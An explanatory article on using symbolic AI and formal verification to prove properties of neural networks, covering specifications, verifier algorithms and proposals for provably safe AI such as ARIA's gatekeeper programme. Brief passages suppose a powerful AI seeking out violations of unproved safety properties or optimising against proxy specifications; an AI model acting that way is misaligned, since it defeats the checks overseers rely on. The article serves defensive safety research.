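# Good Old-Fashioned AI and formal theorem proving as tools for understanding neural networks

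## What symbolic AI is and what it could say about a neural network

Good Old-Fashioned AI (GOFAI), or symbolic AI, is artificial intelligence that people build by hand from explicit symbols, rules and search. The designers of a neural network instead fix the general form of a large calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in it, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Most AI today consists of such networks, and nobody can tell by reading the numbers what a given network will do. Symbolic AI and its close relative, formal theorem proving, use exact statements and derivations that a program can check step by step. A trained network is a definite mathematical object, so it is reasonable to ask whether these methods can establish anything about it.

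### Symbolic AI and its tools

The philosopher John Haugeland coined the name "Good Old-Fashioned AI" (GOFAI) in the 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, when the approach was already losing its hold on the field. The interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis, 2006) describes how it began. Its founders held that intelligence needs a large stock of facts about the world and a flexible ability to reason from them. In the early 1950s the work of Alan Turing, John McCarthy and Allen Newell made it clear that computers can manipulate any symbols for which somebody has written precise rules, not only numbers. Formal logic is rule-governed manipulation of symbols, and philosophers had tied logic to thinking since Aristotle, so the research programme was a fairly obvious next step. It dominated AI for about a quarter of a century. But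 AI also includes connectionism, the study of neural networks, so Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, calls it a mistake to use "GOFAI" and "AI" interchangeably.

In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy objects that Haugeland's book leaves out something essential, because it never discusses mathematical logic as a way of representing what a machine knows. McCarthy proposed writing down what a system needs to know in a formal language and letting a general-purpose algorithm work out what to do, as Belle recounts in *On the relevance of logic for AI*. An outsider can read such a representation and can change the system's behaviour by adding a statement to it. McCarthy illustrates the point with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned how much weight to give to features such as kings, single men and control of the centre. Human players also know that one king can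 hold two opposing single men against the edge of the board, but the program's scoring formula had no natural place for that fact. Anyone who wanted to add it had to know how the program worked inside, which McCarthy compared to "education by brain surgery". His complaint applies more strongly to a modern neural network.

Five tools from this tradition matter here. Logic provides a language in which every statement has exact truth conditions, with rules for deriving some statements from others. An automaton is an abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols one at a time; the simplest kind has finitely many states. Search goes through possibilities, such as moves in chess, until one meets a stated condition. Planning looks for a sequence of actions from a given situation to a goal. Theorem proving looks for a derivation of a statement from axioms, and a proof assistant such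 as Lean checks that each step is valid. These tools remained in use after GOFAI lost its dominance. Belle lists automated planning, constraint satisfaction, database theory and program verification among the areas that still use logic.

### A common origin

Neural networks and symbolic logic share an ancestor. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, assumed that a neuron either fires or does not. It fires when enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and no inhibitory input did. The firing of a neuron then amounts to a proposition that is true or false at each moment. Write N₃(t) for "neuron 3 fires at time t". If neuron 3 needs signals from both neuron 1 and neuron 2, then

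N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) and N₂(t−1).

A lower threshold turns the "and" into an "or", and an inhibitory connection supplies "and not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that every net without loops has a description in such formulas. They also proved the converse, that a net exists for every formula of this kind that comes out false when all its elementary parts are false. (A neuron that receives no signal stays silent, hence the condition.)

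Their example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment produces a feeling of heat, while a longer touch produces only cold. Let N₁ and N₂ be the heat and cold receptors, and N₃ and N₄ the neurons for the two sensations:

N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

A touch that lasts one step makes the bracket true and N₄ false, so the net registers heat. The formulas also imply, though McCulloch and Pitts do not mention it, that the net registers a flash of heat when a long cold touch ends, because the bracket becomes true then too. One can derive this without simulating the net.

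In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts set out to calculate how a given net behaves and to construct a net that behaves as required. They could solve both problems with the same logic because their neurons were all-or-none and the connections never changed. Today's networks compute with real numbers, and training, rather than a person, sets their connections. Once training stops, however, the connections are fixed, as they were in McCulloch and Pitts's nets.

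### What a trained network is

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a network as a graph of small operations which together define a function from one list of numbers to another. For an image classifier, the input list holds pixel intensities and the output list holds one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. The commonest simple layer computes

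h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The function max(0, x) has the name ReLU, for rectified linear unit. A ReLU is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes its input through unchanged. Once it is settled which units are on, the rest of the calculation consists of multiplying by constants and adding, and logic and algebra handle that well. The difficulty lies in the number of combinations: n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

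Current language models use an architecture called the transformer, which adds an operation called attention. The model splits a text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. An attention layer computes three more lists from each position's list: a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of the positions it may read from, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average those positions' values. This lets a pronoun draw information from the name it refers to. Layers of attention alternate with layers much like the one above, and the model finally gives a probability for each possible next token. The transformer too is a fixed function of its input. The variety in a chatbot's answers comes mostly from a separate step that picks a token at random according to the probabilities.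 Attention is harder to reason about than ReLU because its weights depend on the input and converting scores into weights involves exponentials.

### Building AI and analysing it

Learning proved more successful than GOFAI as a way to build AI. GOFAI ran into what researchers called the problem of relevance, which Haugeland and Pagondiotis illustrate with a sentence Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know that "pen" means a playpen here, since boxes do not fit into fountain pens. A program can store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it must also work out that size is what matters, and there are too many combinations of facts it might consult. If the previous sentence concerned lost microfilm, the box might be tiny and the answer might change. Haugeland thought GOFAI's neglect of perception and skilled action was an even deeper fault. Belle quotes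 the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski on early computer vision, which worked on identically painted blocks under fixed lighting but did not scale to real scenes. Belle still favours systems that combine logic with learning, but few people now expect to hand-code general intelligence.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that methods exploiting growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. One of his examples is chess, where massive search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what human players understand. Because search is itself a classical symbolic tool, the chess case is evidence against handwritten knowledge but somewhat supports symbolic methods in general.

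There is a serious argument that GOFAI's failure at building AI carries over to analysing it. Someone who explains a network by rules seems to be writing the same rules that GOFAI's programmers could not find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) quotes the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on a network that recognises pedestrians: if simple rules for the task existed, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago." The article adds an argument from size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, the model would not have needed to be so large. A summary will tend to leave out the rare cases, where much of the danger lies. The article also likens people who hope to reverse-engineer networks to GOFAI's "neats", researchers who favoured tidy theories.

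Analysts of a neural network have a different job from GOFAI's programmers. The programmers had to supply knowledge of an open-ended world, and their programs failed wherever that knowledge had gaps. An analyst has every weight of the network and needs only to make true statements about it, even if they are partial. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues similarly that networks are closed, deterministic systems that we built, and that biologists are not discouraged by much less favourable conditions. Some people go further and think analysis requires symbolic methods. Casper's *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* claims that reverse-engineering a network requires program synthesis, program induction or translation between programming languages. A commenter found this "possible but far from obvious", which seems about right. Researchers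 were already extracting rules from small trained networks in the 1990s.

The reply removes the problem of relevance but not the explosion of combinations, which reappears as the 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Albarghouthi translates ReLU networks into logical formulas about linear inequalities. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. AI Frontiers also reports that a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and that those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Potts, who defends the field, concedes that it has yet to produce a clear success in safety.

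### Three meanings of "understanding"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understanding", which can mean at least three things: being able to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried, having a description of its mechanism that is shorter than the list of weights, or having a guarantee that some property holds for every input in a stated set.

A network small enough to read shows how these differ. It has two inputs, x and y, and two ReLU units, and its output is

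max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).

This network's output is easy to predict. For inputs 3 and 5, it is 2. A shorter description of the network is that it computes the distance between its inputs, |x − y|. A guarantee would be that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

In this case the short description also provides the other two. In large networks, one can have one without the others. Hinton's objection applies to short, complete descriptions of a whole skill. It is much weaker against guarantees, because one can prove, without any rule for what a pedestrian looks like, that small changes in brightness leave a particular image's label unchanged. The properties that Albarghouthi considers all have the form "for any input of this kind, the output is of that kind", and don't mention the mechanism. They do require a precise statement of what one wants, and nobody can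 give a complete one for a task like recognising cats.

### Testing and proof

The normal way to evaluate a network is to run it on examples that were not in its training data and count the errors. This measures average performance on similar inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, explain that this cannot give a guarantee because a test that finds n failures shows that at least n inputs fail, while security requires knowing that at most n do. Statistical learning theory gives upper limits on the error rate, but they are often too loose for engineers to use and normally cover only inputs from the same source as the training data.

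The small network above shows how much the average and worst case can differ. If x and y are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average output is one third. The output can exceed 0.99, but it does so for only one random input in 10,000. If somebody claimed that the output never exceeds 0.99, 1,000 random tests would miss the error about nine times in ten.

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that matched human performance on average at finding their way through 3D mazes. A deliberate search for bad cases found very simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal, and random sampling almost never produced such mazes. Deliberate search is much better than random testing, but it can still miss failures. The paper also reports that many image classifiers looked robust under weak attacks and then got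 essentially nothing right under stronger ones.

In *Structured programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that ordinary programs have far too many possible inputs for sampling to establish correctness, so testing can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on that remark, notes that testing does prove correctness when the inputs are finite in number and every one is tried. This rarely helps with neural networks, because even 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades, about as small as image recognition gets, allow roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ inputs. A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, or a finite but enormous number, in a manageable number of steps.

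### Soundness and completeness

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a claim about it, then proves the claim, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. The verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false claim. Soundness is easy to lose when extending a verifier to larger networks. Goodfellow and Papernot discuss a verifier that could handle large image classifiers only by assuming that only some of the hidden units matter for each input. It would miss an attack that works through one of the ignored units, so a result of "proved" was not an absolute guarantee.

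A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every claim of the kind it accepts. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

A simple verifier might fail to prove that |x − y| never exceeds 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, even though this is true. Working layer by layer, it calculates that each of the two ReLU units outputs something between 0 and 1, then adds the two upper limits to get a maximum output of 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores the fact that the two units are never on together. A verifier that splits the problem into cases can prove it. Where x is at least y, the output is x − y, elsewhere it is y − x, and neither can exceed 1. Kohli and colleagues describe their own, much more refined method as sound but incomplete in the same sense. If its bound is tight enough,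 no violation exists, but if the bound is too loose, the property may still be true. Splitting into cases removes this incompleteness, but it can require far more computation. The two units here needed only two cases, and every further unit can double the number.

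## Writing the claim as a formula

A verifier needs its claim in a form that leaves nothing to interpretation. For a network f, the usual form is

for every input x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)).

P specifies which inputs the claim covers, and Q specifies what the output must then be like. In the earlier claim about |x − y|, P was "both inputs lie between 0 and 1" and Q was "the output is at most 1". Together they make up a specification. Verifiers receive it as a description of a counterexample, which is an input for which P holds and Q fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool in this yearly contest proves a property by showing that no input fits that description.

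### Three real specifications

Local robustness is the standard example. It means that small changes to one particular input leave the label alone. Suppose the network gives image x the label c, and write fⱼ for its score for label j. The claim is

for every x′: if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f_c(x′) > fⱼ(x′) for every other label j.

Somebody has to choose ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, and it must be small enough that no permitted change could alter what the picture shows. The claim covers only one picture and those close to it. It does not require c to be correct, so a network that labels a cat "dog" can still be robust.

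Ordinary training often fails to produce even this. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested a variant in which the right label's score must stay above a threshold. When a network learned to classify images of handwritten digits from data alone, a verifier could not confirm the property for any of the test cases. When they added a training penalty for violating the formula, the verifier could confirm it for 46% of cases on average.

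The second example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten rules for them to satisfy. Each network reads five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft in feet, the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to one's own (both angles in radians), and the two speeds in feet per second. It scores five pieces of advice, four of them turns and the fifth "clear of conflict", and the lowest score wins. The third rule says that if an intruder is straight ahead and coming closer, the advice must not be "clear of conflict":

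if 1500 ≤ distance ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ direction ≤ 0.06, relative heading ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The formula defines "straight ahead" as within about three and a half degrees and "coming closer" as having a heading almost opposite to one's own. It is precise but narrow. It does not cover an intruder 1,400 feet away, and a network that advised turning the wrong way would still satisfy it.

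Monotonicity, the third kind, says that raising one input never lowers the output. If a network scores loan applications by income and existing debt, a lender may want a guarantee that a higher income never hurts:

for all x and x′: if income(x) ≤ income(x′) and debt(x) = debt(x′), then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

This formula applies the network twice, to two different applicants, and until recently the standard language for such claims could not express that.

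### What VNN-LIB 2.0 added

That language is VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 assumed a single network with one input list and one output list. People who wanted to compare two runs of a network had to merge two copies into one larger network first. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is no longer the one that anybody deploys, and that a verifier cannot reuse what it has worked out about one copy for the other. In version 2.0 the lender's claim looks like this, apart from a line with the version number:

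```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The line "equal-to f" specifies that g is the same network as f. The three assertions describe a counterexample in which the second applicant earns at least as much as the first, owes the same, and gets a lower score. If no pair of applicants satisfies all three, the network is monotone in income.

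A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", declares that two networks have the same structure but different weights, so a user can ask whether a compressed copy still behaves like the original. Another keyword lets users refer to values inside the network, such as the output of an attention layer. Version 2.0 also requires users to state the number format, because networks run on rounded numbers while many verifiers model them with exact ones.

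Version 1.0 had no official grammar either, and verifiers accepted incompatible dialects. It also lacked a formal semantics, which would define exactly which mathematical problem a query represents, so nobody could prove that a verifier handled queries correctly. Roy and colleagues supply both and have written the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda. Adoption has been quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support.

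A VNN-LIB 2.0 query tests only whether some set of inputs satisfies all the assertions, so it can establish or refute a "for all" statement, but not one with a "there is" nested inside it. It cannot express "Every rejected applicant could get the loan by paying off at most £1,000 of debt", because this means that for every rejected applicant there is a repayment of at most £1,000 that would get them the loan.

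### Concepts that have no formula

Claims like "if the image contains a pedestrian, the car brakes" are harder to write as formulas. P would have to be a condition on pixel values that holds for exactly the images that contain a pedestrian, and Hinton's objection applies because nobody has such a rule. "The model is not deceptive" is harder still, because whether the same words are honest or deceptive depends on what is true, what the speaker believes and what the listener will conclude, none of which is contained in the tokens.

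A formula that restricts only the network's outputs can sometimes avoid the undefinable concept. Flinkow and colleagues trained a network to report which faces of a die are visible in a photograph. They have no formula for "shows a four", but some combinations of faces cannot be visible together, so they can require that the network never report such a combination for any input near an image in the data set. This rules out impossible answers, but a network can still pass while reporting a wrong combination that is possible.

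Another workaround is to use a second network as the predicate. With a pedestrian detector g, the claim becomes "for every image x, if g(x) > 0.9, the controller brakes", which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express because it allows several networks in one query. The resulting theorem is about g's output, so if g misses pedestrians in dark clothing, the theorem doesn't cover them, and a controller trained on the same photographs may well miss them too. The verifier will also search all possible images, including noise patterns that g scores highly, so it may report counterexamples in which no one would see a pedestrian.

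The safeNLP benchmark in the competition illustrates a third option, for text. A language model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to reflect its meaning, and a small classifier labels the sentence using a 30-number version of the embedding. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The specification defines a box around the embeddings of a sentence and some variants of it, and requires the same label everywhere in the box. This is also local robustness, with similarity between embeddings used as a proxy for similarity in meaning.

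The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, but not the far larger language model that produces the embeddings. If the language model places an unusual rewording outside the box, the guarantee does not apply to it. If it places a sentence with a different meaning inside the box, the network is guaranteed to give the wrong answer. The proof does not limit how often either happens.

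These substitutes are all proxies, and they become less reliable when something optimises against them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that aren't in the text. The requirement could instead be that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read off its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system pursues the proxy as a target. Because of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, a specification for a strong planner has to be much more accurate than one for a passive classifier.

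### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless propose the most ambitious use of specifications so far. They argue that safety may be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, "the car does not hit anyone" is a statement about positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define "correctly detects a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Proving that the car does not hit anyone requires knowing how its outputs affect those positions. Their framework therefore has three components: a world model, which mathematically describes the effects of the system's outputs; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a bound on the probability that it fails, both relative to the world model.

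For a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model covers the car's other components, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. People are hard to predict, so the model may specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier must show that the car is safe whichever of them happens. While the car is driving, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold. If they do not, a simpler backup system with fewer guarantees takes over.

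The framework grades each component on a scale. World models range from none, through black-box simulators, to models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. Specifications range from human judges' intuitions to a complete encoding of everything people want, with the neural predicates described above in the middle. Dalrymple and colleagues count a verifier as strong only if it gives at least a known bound on how much of the system's behaviour it has yet to cover, a standard that testing, even by automated attack, does not meet.

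A guarantee of this kind inherits the errors of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

The prospects vary across their examples. For translating a program from C to Rust, the specification is that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security holes, and the world model consists mainly of assumptions about inputs and attackers. For a medical agent, the specification is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and the world model is a model of the human body. Researchers could start on the translation project now, but the medical project still needs a specification that does more than restate the problem.

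### The case for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the stricter argument that only proof is an adequate safeguard against a system more intelligent than its makers. No AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, and checking a proof takes little computation even when finding it was hard. One checker for all of mainstream mathematics is 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and the proof that it meets its specification, as long as they control the specification and the checker. Under their proposal, chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would run only programs that came with a valid proof.

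They propose that neural networks discover useful algorithms, which people or other AIs would then rewrite as ordinary code and verify. They do not expect to prove much about large networks themselves, whose workings they consider too messy. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method turned a network that adds numbers into a Python program, which his group then proved correct for all numbers.

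Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can be enough. Gödel's completeness theorem says that a statement has a proof if it is true in every model of the axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some violation of it must exist, and a powerful AI may find it. If the property does hold, a proof exists, but it might consist of checking every state of the machine, which could take longer than the age of the universe, so failing to find a proof is poor evidence of a flaw.

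### Objections and replies

An early objection was that a proof of an AI system's safety might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making this point, and he also doubted that "provably safe" general AI was feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer. Current physics is extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and the specification can require the system to stay within them.

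A harder problem, raised in Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data on starting conditions to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede the second point, noting that nobody could tell from a perfect theory of physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on what human cells contain. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which theirs at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out a catastrophic plan reliably would also need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. This last reply is weak because an attacker needs a model good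 enough for one plan to work, while a safety proof has to cover every plan.

The disagreement is clearest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical design systems to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such specifications would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because so much human RNA still has no known function. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more modest goal, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, the specification only involves comparing strings, and ordinary software verification can handle it. It would not stop anyone from making a pathogen that is missing from the list.

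Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. He considers it uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro answer that networks succeed because they learn well, so a conventional program that uses the algorithm a network has learned should run just as well. That may be true of addition, but nobody has yet extracted such a program from a large language model, so for now Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument.

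### ARIA's programme in late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One branch was to develop the tools, another to train specialised AI to use them, and a third to apply the results in the physical world.

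Most of that plan has changed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities. ARIA cancelled the training branch and moved its £18 million to tools. It later dropped the next round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds a political reason for the change: timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely.

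According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, by late November 2026 the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The choice is sensible because people can write specifications for such software, and there is a precedent. Ammann notes that in an earlier US programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. But the proofs will mostly concern programs that AI helps to write and verify, and will establish little about the networks that help write them. Some research on specifying and certifying learned systems continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on logic for verified machine learning, co-led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, one of Flinkow's co-authors.

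Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is therefore also funding tools that help people write specifications, find hidden assumptions in them and look for cases where they allow something nobody wanted.

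## Proving or refuting the claim with a verifier

Finding a counterexample is often easier for a verifier than proving the claim. A standard method, projected gradient descent, starts with a permitted input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that brings the output closest to violating the claim, while keeping it within the permitted set. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. If the search fails, the verifier has to reason about all the permitted inputs at once.

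A network with one input x between −1 and 1 is enough to show how this works. It has two ReLU units and one output:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

The claim that y never exceeds 0.6 is true, because y is 0 for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5 since b grows as fast as a from there. A graph shows this when there is only one input, but a function of thousands of inputs can't be graphed this way, so a verifier has to calculate whether the claim holds.

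### Splitting into cases

The most direct method is to treat each on/off pattern separately:

| Unit a | Unit b | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | y = x, so at most 0.5 |
| on | on | x ≥ 0.5 | y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| off | on | none, as x would have to be both ≤ 0 and ≥ 0.5 | none |

The output cannot exceed 0.6 in any row, which proves the claim. Everything within a row is linear, so checking a row means solving a linear programme, which computers do quickly even with many variables. However, there can be too many rows to check.

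Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017 together with the ACAS Xu rules, is designed to avoid most of the case splits. It treats the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and at first ignores the connection between them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programmes, then looks for values that satisfy all the other constraints. If there are none, the claim is proved without any splitting. Otherwise, Reluplex corrects the values that don't match their ReLUs. In the small network, it might begin with x = 0, a = 0.7 and b = 0, which gives y = 0.7, but a should be 0. Raising x to 0.7 makes a correct but b wrong, since b should now be 0.2. Correcting b lowers y to 0.5, which is no longer a counterexample. Reluplex splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it many times.

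Some later tools borrow more from logic solvers. NeuralSAT, for example, uses clause learning. Once it finds that b cannot be on while a is off, it can record "if b is on, a is on" as a new rule and skip every later case that breaks it. Other tools give each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1 and pass the whole problem to a general optimiser. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) say that the logical and optimisation approaches take a lot of computation, which led researchers to push whole sets of inputs through the network.

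### Bounding every input at once

Abstract interpretation replaces each layer with an operation on sets that never leaves out a possible output. The final set may also contain outputs that the network cannot produce. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if this larger set satisfies the claim, the network must satisfy it too. The method therefore never proves a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one if the sets grow too much.

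The simplest sets are intervals. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, b lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest value of a minus the smallest value of b is 1, so y ≤ 1. As with |x − y| earlier, the bound is correct but too loose, because intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same x.

Zonotopes keep some of that dependence. They represent every value as a sum of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. Multiplying by weights and adding loses nothing in this form, but a ReLU that could be on or off has to be enclosed between two parallel lines. Here a lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, so one can write it as 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, where e is a new unknown. The same treatment of b gives 0.25x + 0.0625 + 0.1875e′. Subtracting, the two x terms partly cancel:

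y = 0.25x + 0.1875 + 0.25e − 0.1875e′ ≤ 0.875.

Linear relaxation, the method behind the verifier CROWN (2018), allows the lines above and below the ReLU to have different slopes. On the interval from −1 to 1, the graph of a lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2. For b, what matters is a lower limit, because y subtracts it. Any line b ≥ α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Together these give

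y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

CROWN's usual rule of thumb sets α to 0 here, because the input of b reaches further below zero than above it. The bound is then 1, no better than the interval bound. The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. At α = 0.5 the x terms cancel and the bound falls to 0.75.

No other choice of lines does better. The relaxation allows x = 0.5, a = 0.75 and b = 0, although a is actually 0.5 when x = 0.5. In larger networks, such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Albarghouthi says these methods "can make stupid mistakes" through severe over-approximation, but work well in practice.

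### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine bounds with case splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The verifier keeps a queue of subproblems, starting with the original problem. It takes a subproblem from the queue, bounds the output, and computes a margin that is positive if the bound proves the claim. If the margin is negative, the verifier picks a ReLU and adds two copies of the subproblem to the queue, one with the ReLU on and one with it off. The claim is proved when the queue is empty.

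For the small network, the first margin is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15, so the verifier splits on the sign of x. If x is negative, both units are off, y is 0 and the margin is 0.6. If x is positive, a equals x exactly, and with α = 1

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5,

which leaves a margin of 0.1. Two cases therefore prove the claim, and they also give the true maximum. With intervals, splitting on both units would not be enough, because for x between 0.5 and 1 they still allow a = 1 and b = 0. One would have to cut the input range into five slices instead.

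If the claim were y ≤ 0.4, splitting would lead to the case where both units are on and the margin is −0.1, with nothing left to split. The network is linear there, so any x in that case, such as 0.7, is a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because splitting every unit leaves only linear cases, which can be decided exactly.

Verifiers can also split the range of an input, which works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. For image classifiers, splitting ReLUs usually works better. A split deep inside the network restricts an internal value, which is harder to take into account than a restriction on the input x. The β in α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of recent years, refers to extra terms that build these restrictions into the linear bounds. This lets the program work on many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

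The number of cases depends on how many ReLUs could be either on or off for the permitted inputs. If x were known to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, both units would always be on and there would be nothing to split. Ren and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN produced trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems on five image classifiers. They also found that margins nearly always grow as the splits accumulate, so a verifier can fix several ReLUs at once and go back if it has skipped too far. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%.

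### What NP-completeness implies

One can show that verification is hard by disguising a known hard problem as a neural network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The ReLU

max(0, q − p − r)

outputs 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. With one such unit per clause, the sum of the outputs is 0 exactly when the values satisfy the whole list. Fractions also have to be ruled out, since a network's inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The expression max(0, p) − max(0, 2p − 1) does this, because it is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes both sums zero can therefore solve 3-SAT, even though the network has only one hidden layer. In the other direction, somebody who receives the on/off pattern of a counterexample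 can check it quickly with a linear programme. These two facts together make the search for a counterexample NP-complete.

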